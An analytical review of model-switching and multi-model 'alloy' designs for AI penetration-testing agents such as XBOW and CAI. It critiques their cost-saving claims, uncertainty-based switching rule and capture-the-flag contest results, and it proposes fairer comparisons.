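The closest independent repetitions of XBOW's experiment come from coding, although other security researchers could test alloys on the 104 web challenges XBOW has published. SWE-bench (2025), the project behind a software repair benchmark, had a simple agent choose between models at random on 50 tasks.

| Models combined | Solved by the alloy | Solved by each model alone |
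| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 | 39 | 32 and 33 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 32 and 29 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 31 | 32 and 32 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 20 | 32 and 16 |
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 32, 33 and 29 |

The alloy of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 was the only one that beat both of its models. It also did so in a larger test, in which the agent alternated between the two models and solved 66.6% of the tasks. With random switching, this alloy cost about 30 cents per task, roughly midway between the two models' own costs. SWE-bench suggests that it gained because the two models were equally good. But GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were also equally good, and their alloy gained nothing, which fits XBOW's finding about models from one provider. The alloy of GPT-5 and Gemini gained nothing either, although those models came from different providers. With 50 tasks,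 a difference of two or three tasks means little, but the results don't support XBOW's claim that alloys generally beat their members.

Spurrier (2025), in *Alloyed agents*, reports a larger gain from the same two models. His company, Engine, sells a coding agent and compared results on about 500 tasks from its users. Users accepted the alloy's changes over 15 percentage points more often than those of either model alone. The gap is unlikely to be chance if the tasks were split roughly evenly. But users could choose their own model, so the groups weren't fully comparable, and users can accept a change without testing it. The alloy also kept working when one provider had an outage.

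LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* describes a more expensive design, in which three models each propose the next step and one of them merges the proposals. This design solved 14 of 21 command-line tasks, while Claude Fable 5 alone solved nine. Total spending rose from $67.13 to $91.64, but the cost per solved task fell from $7.46 to $6.55. Seven tasks were solved by only one of the two setups, six of them by the three-model design. If each setup were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these tasks, a split at least that uneven would happen 12.5% of the time. The extra money could also have paid for second attempts at about seven of the 12 tasks that Fable 5 failed.

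XBOW rejected designs of this kind because they multiply the number of model calls, and it would rather start more runs. It also decided against having one model plan and another carry out the work, because of the overhead. Ethiack favours that division for its own hacking agent and says a good combination reaches at least 95% of the best performance at about half the cost.

### When a better model arrives

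A month after publishing the alloy result, XBOW replaced the alloy with GPT-5, and the pass rate on its internal benchmarks rose from 55% to 79%. The median number of turns to an exploit fell from 24 to 17. De Moor and Ziegler note that GPT-5 often writes long sequences of commands in a single turn, so fewer turns don't necessarily mean less work, and an 80-turn limit suits the model well.

In a single run on live websites, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the older alloy had found. It may have missed some of the others by chance, since XBOW normally examines a site several times, but some may have been bugs that suited Sonnet or Gemini better.

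By April 2026, XBOW was using different models for different parts of its system. *GPT-5.5* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities in the company's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5 had done much better earlier, with a 79% pass rate, so the benchmark had probably become harder. An alloy with GPT-5.5 could find at most another 10% of these vulnerabilities, and only if the other model finds ones that GPT-5.5 misses. Ziegler gives results only for single models, so it isn't clear whether a suitable partner exists.

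## A cheap model that calls an expensive one: the CAI agent

CAI, the hacking agent made by Alias Robotics, runs by default on the company's own model, alias1, and switches to a more expensive support model only when alias1's output looks uncertain. XBOW's harness, by contrast, picks a model at random for each turn. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues project that CAI's approach would cut the cost of a billion tokens by 98%, from $5,940 to $119. They say solve rates are comparable but give no measured rate for alias1 and a support model working together.

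### Choosing the two models

The company says it chose its models using Cybench results under the two sets of limits described earlier. Such results could be useful for choosing them. The base model makes most of the calls, so a natural choice is the model that solves the most tasks under the tighter limits. The support model matters only where the base model fails, so its total score is a poor basis for choosing it.

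Suppose the base model solves 20 of 33 challenges. Model X solves 26, including 19 that the base model already solves, so it adds 7. Model Y solves 22, including 12 that the base model already solves, so it adds 10. Y is the better candidate despite its lower score, but only results for each challenge would show this.

Even those results are only a rough guide, because a support model takes over for a few turns in a conversation that another model started, rather than doing a whole run itself. Ganz and colleagues found that stronger models did worse when they continued a weaker model's conversation than when they started afresh.

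Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present their two Cybench charts as the selection criteria, but they don't explain how they used the charts to choose Claude Opus 4.5, the support model in their cost calculation. They also don't report which challenges Opus solves that alias1 misses. According to the captions, alias1 did best under both sets of limits, which supports using it as the base model but doesn't justify any particular choice of support model.

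The company does seem to have the data it would need. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) has a chart showing which Cybench challenges each model solved in at least one of three attempts. The chart ranks the models by how many challenges they solved, rather than by how many they solved that alias1 did not.

### The switching rule

The harness combines two measures of uncertainty. The first is perplexity, which depends on the probability *p* that the model gave to each of the *N* tokens it wrote. The harness converts perplexity into a score between 0 and 1, using the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, |*V*|:

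$$P=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)\qquad\qquad H_p=\frac{\log P}{\log |V|}$$

The score is 0 when the model is certain of every token, which gives a perplexity of 1, and 1 when the model chooses at random from its whole vocabulary.

The second measure is the model's stated confidence *c* that it will solve the task, which the harness converts into an entropy. The two measures then go into a weighted harmonic mean, typically with weights of 0.7 and 0.3:

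$$H_c=-c\log c-(1-c)\log(1-c)\qquad\qquad E=\left(\frac{0.7}{H_p}+\frac{0.3}{H_c}\right)^{-1}$$

When *E* exceeds a threshold, the support model takes over for *k* calls. Then alias1 resumes and the harness checks again.

The first row of the table uses an average perplexity of 1.21, from the one session that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues illustrate. The other rows use hypothetical values. All rows assume a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and base-2 logarithms for the entropy so that its maximum is 1.

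| Perplexity | Stated confidence | Perplexity score | Entropy of confidence | Combined value *E* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.21 | 70% | 0.016 | 0.881 | 0.023 |
| 2.00 | 70% | 0.058 | 0.881 | 0.081 |
| 2.00 | 99% | 0.058 | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| 2.00 | 1% | 0.058 | 0.081 | 0.063 |

For the first row, the calculation is 1/(0.7/0.016 + 0.3/0.881), or about 1/(43.8 + 0.3).

The last two rows show a flaw in the rule. A model that is almost certain to fail gets the same low value as one that is almost certain to succeed, so it is less likely to get help than a model with 70% confidence. Entropy works well for a yes-or-no question such as whether a file is malicious, where a confident "no" is as useful as a confident "yes". For a forecast of the agent's own success, 1 − *c* would make more sense.

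Stated confidence also has very little influence on the result, so the rule depends almost entirely on perplexity. At a perplexity of 1.21, raising the confidence from 50% to 95% lowers *E* by less than 2%, because the perplexity score is tiny and a harmonic mean stays close to its smallest component. Giving confidence so little weight may do little harm, since the models in BAGEN were poor at recognising that a run would fail.

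The description of the rule is also inconsistent. In the main text, the harness switches when *E* rises above the threshold, but in a chart caption it switches when *E* falls below it. According to another sentence, support models activate only when both measures of uncertainty are low. The first version is almost certainly the intended one, because the chart shows a handover at a spike in perplexity. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also give no value for the threshold, so nobody could reproduce the rule from their description.

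A perplexity rule may also miss some of the most expensive failures. An agent that keeps repeating the same command, as Kolibri-1 often did, probably assigns a high probability to every token in it, so *E* stays low and the support model is never called.

### Rebuilding the 98% saving

| Setup | Cost per billion tokens | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | $5,940 | |
| alias1 with support, *k* = 20 | $1,188 | 80% |
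| alias1 with support, *k* = 10 | $594 | 90% |
| alias1 with support, *k* = 5 | $297 | 95% |
| alias1 with support, *k* = 2 | $119 | 98% |

Each cost in the published table is *k*% of $5,940. This is correct if Opus handles *k* calls in every 100 and alias1's calls cost nothing. In the switching rule, though, *k* is the number of calls in a single handover. The two meanings agree only if the harness hands over exactly once in every 100 calls.

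Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't report how often handovers happened. In the session they illustrate, a handover came at the eighth call. If alias1 regularly made eight calls and Opus then made two, Opus would handle 20% of the calls and the saving would be 80% instead of 98%.

The starting figure of $5,940 doesn't match the stated prices either. At the average of 7.3 cents per call worked out earlier, a billion tokens, or about 71,000 calls, would cost about $5,180. The cost would reach $5,940 if each call used nearly 690 output tokens instead of 125. This error doesn't affect the percentage saved, but the calculation also ignores the discount for cached text, which would make using Opus alone much cheaper.

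The price of alias1 matters far more. The calculation treats the model as free, but Alias Robotics' *Get Started with CAI PRO* lists the subscription at €350 a month. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues equate a billion tokens with roughly a month of continuous work by one agent, so using that many tokens would require about a month's subscription.

In May 2026, the company priced a newer model quite differently. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, used a rate of $5 per million tokens for alias2-mini, the same as the input price of Opus 4.5. In one harness, the model used about a billion tokens on 33 Cybench challenges, at a stated cost of $5,122. (The company Alias Robotics also sells alias2-mini by subscription, with nominally unlimited tokens.)

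The next table recalculates the monthly saving with Opus handling 2% of the calls and a euro worth $1.08.

| Price of the base model | Opus 4.5 alone | Base model with support | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $5,180 | $104 | 98% |
| €350 a month | $5,180 | $480 | 91% |
| $5 per million tokens | $5,180 | $5,000 | 3% |

For a heavy user with a subscription, the relevant saving is 91%, which is still very large if the performance holds up. Someone who uses less than about 70 million tokens a month would pay less for Opus alone. Alias Robotics' *CAI Pricing & Plans* puts the break-even point at about 230 million tokens, apparently using the cheaper GPT-5 for comparison.

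### Five contests in 2025

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present CAI's contest results as evidence that the design works.

| Contest | Teams | CAI's result | Time active | Final rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 19 of 20 flags | 3 hours | 21st, first among AI teams |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 30 of 77 flags | 3 hours | 859th |
| Dragos OT | over 1,200 | 32 of 34 | 24 hours | 6th |
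| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 58 solves | 24 hours | 21st |
| Neurogrid | 155 AI teams | 41 of 45 flags | 43 to 48 hours | 1st |

CAI was fast. It was 22nd of more than 8,000 teams at Cyber Apocalypse when the company stopped it after three hours. It led the Dragos contest during hours 7 to 8 but finished sixth after the company paused it halfway through. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless describe the Dragos result as "Rank 1". In AI vs Humans, CAI tied on points with the next AI team and ranked ahead because it captured its last flag 30 minutes earlier.

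The strongest result comes from Neurogrid, a contest run by Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 of the registered AI teams attempted at least one challenge, all with human oversight. CAI captured 41 flags. No AI team could have captured more than 42, because three challenges were not solved by any AI team. The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

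The five contests can't support the claim that alias1 with two-call handovers to Opus 4.5 matches Opus 4.5 alone, though Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite them for it. According to *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), that contest ran from 20 to 24 November. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on the 24th, when the other four contests were already over. Unless Alias Robotics had early access, CAI can't have used Opus 4.5 for more than the end of Neurogrid, if at all.

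CAI may have used other support models, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't name them or count the handovers. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent in the Dragos contest as powered by alias1. Without a count of handovers, we can't tell whether the support models made half the calls in these contests or none.

Other differences between the teams could easily explain the results. After Pointer Overflow, the company improved CAI's ability to recover from errors and save its progress before the agent won Neurogrid. Preparation also varied widely. In contests organised by Palisade Research, including AI vs Humans, CAI's team spent about 500 hours building its system, while another participant spent 17 hours on prompts, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

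Spending differed too. 0ca, who finished fifth at Neurogrid with 38 flags, began with a free model, Grok 4.1 Fast, on six machines. Grok solved eight challenges. 0ca moved on to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tried GPT-5.1 in Codex only on the last day. It solved four more challenges, two of them rated hard.

This approach also started with a cheap model, but a person decided when to switch. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute 0ca's slow progress to design limitations in competing agents, while 0ca attributes it to caution about spending and would use the strongest models sooner on hard challenges next time. Only three flags separated first place from fifth, and an earlier switch might have closed some of that gap.

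### What a fair test would compare

Measuring the effect of switching would require running alias1 alone, Opus 4.5 alone and the two together on the same challenges, with the same harness and the same limits on time and money. The tests would also need a realistic price for alias1, because otherwise the dollar cap would never stop it.

A fourth setup should hand over to Opus at random moments, equally often. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses this control when testing whether a model's uncertainty is a good reason to pass a question to a larger one. If *ρ* is the cost of a call to the large model relative to the small model's pass, and *r* is the share of questions passed on, the average cost is

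$$\text{cost}(r)=1+\rho r$$

Random handovers at the same *r* cost the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from which questions are handed over. If CAI did equally well with random handovers, the perplexity rule would add nothing beyond access to Opus. This is plausible, since XBOW's alloy switched models at random and scored 11 percentage points higher than its better model alone.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* also suggests a cheap preliminary check, which is to count the questions that the small model gets right and the large model gets wrong. A perfect router can beat the large model only on these questions. If there are hardly any, no signal can raise accuracy much above the large model's, although it could still save money. The limit is less strict for agents, because two models sharing a conversation may solve a task that neither would solve alone.

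The full test would be affordable. Running each of the four setups three times on each of 33 challenges would take 396 runs and cost at most $3,960 with a cap of $10 per run. That is less than the company's stated cost for running alias2-mini once on the same number of challenges in a single harness.

### Later work from Alias Robotics

The company's later papers don't include this test. In February 2026, *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* described the 98% reduction as already achieved, citing the December paper and adding no new measurement.

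In the May paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran a single model, alias2-mini, in four harnesses on 33 Cybench challenges. The best two harnesses solved 15 each. When all four ran at the same time and could share notes, they solved 19. The researchers call the cost comparable, at $5,480 against $5,122, but the $5,122 is for the more expensive of the two best harnesses. The other, based on Codex, cost $1,713, less than a third of the cost of the shared run.

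The results are also hard to rely on because an appendix table conflicts with the main one. In the appendix, the four harnesses solve 29 challenges between them without sharing notes, compared with 17 in the main results. The paper leaves combining different models to future work.

The company's October 2026 paper on compact security models comes closest to a proper test of switching. Its small model, alias3-micro, can either choose between fixed options without writing any text, which takes a fraction of a second, or generate an answer in the usual way. A gate accepts the fast answer when the model's confidence is high and otherwise has the model generate one. Mayoral-Vilches compares the gate with using each mode alone.

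| Task | Fast mode alone | Generation alone | With the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting facts about vulnerabilities | 43.4% | 38.0% | 48.3% |
| Reviewing Java code | 84.1% | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| Judging penetration-test findings | 83.3% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Detecting refusals | 96.5% | 76.7% | 82.3% |

The gate beat both modes on the first two tasks, and on fact extraction it cost about a fifth as much as always generating an answer. On the other two tasks, it did worse than the better mode alone. Mayoral-Vilches attributes the gains to the two modes making mistakes on different cases. When one mode is much better, as in refusal detection, sending cases to the other can add more mistakes than it removes.

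These are single decisions by one model, so they don't show whether a gate between two models would help over a 100-turn hacking run. The paper reports no Cybench score with the gate in use.

### Independent studies of routing

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* deals with single questions. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of penetration-testing agents, gives a more general version of CAI's cost calculation. If a share *f* of the tokens goes to the expensive model and that model costs *r* times as much as the cheap one, then

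$$\frac{\text{cost with routing}}{\text{cost of the expensive model alone}}=f+\frac{1-f}{r}$$

CAI's 98% saving corresponds to an *f* of 0.02 and an infinitely large *r*. If the expensive model costs ten times as much as the cheap one, the same *f* gives a saving of 88%. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses a similar formula that includes the cost of consulting the small model first. At the same price ratio, with 20% of actions passed to the large model, the saving is about 70%.

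*Agentic Security* also warns that retrying failed cheap calls on the expensive model wipes out the saving, and recommends recording the failure and moving on instead. The warning seems too strong for single calls, because with a tenfold price gap the saving disappears only if 90% of the cheap calls fail. Skipping a failed step could also leave the agent unable to finish its task.

The warning makes more sense for whole runs, because a failing agent can use many tokens before anyone intervenes. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) found that the small model often cost more than the large one on three general benchmarks, because it kept working without making progress. Treating alias1 as free leaves out this cost entirely.

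Switching permanently to the expensive model might work better than using it for two calls. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) trained a system to decide, based on the run so far, when to switch permanently to a larger model. In a simulation, at a similar cost, it succeeded 7.4 to 11.1 percentage points more often than methods that chose a model before the task, at each step or after a fixed number of steps. It also had the highest success rate of the learned methods on two real benchmarks, but neither was about security.

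Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* reports that the company's small security model, working with the larger GPT-5.4, scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in large codebases. Four other models scored between 83.2% and 85.6%. The pair ran inside MDASH, Microsoft's own bug-finding system, which may account for much of the lead. Running MDASH with GPT-5.4 alone would show how much the small model improves the score or reduces the cost.
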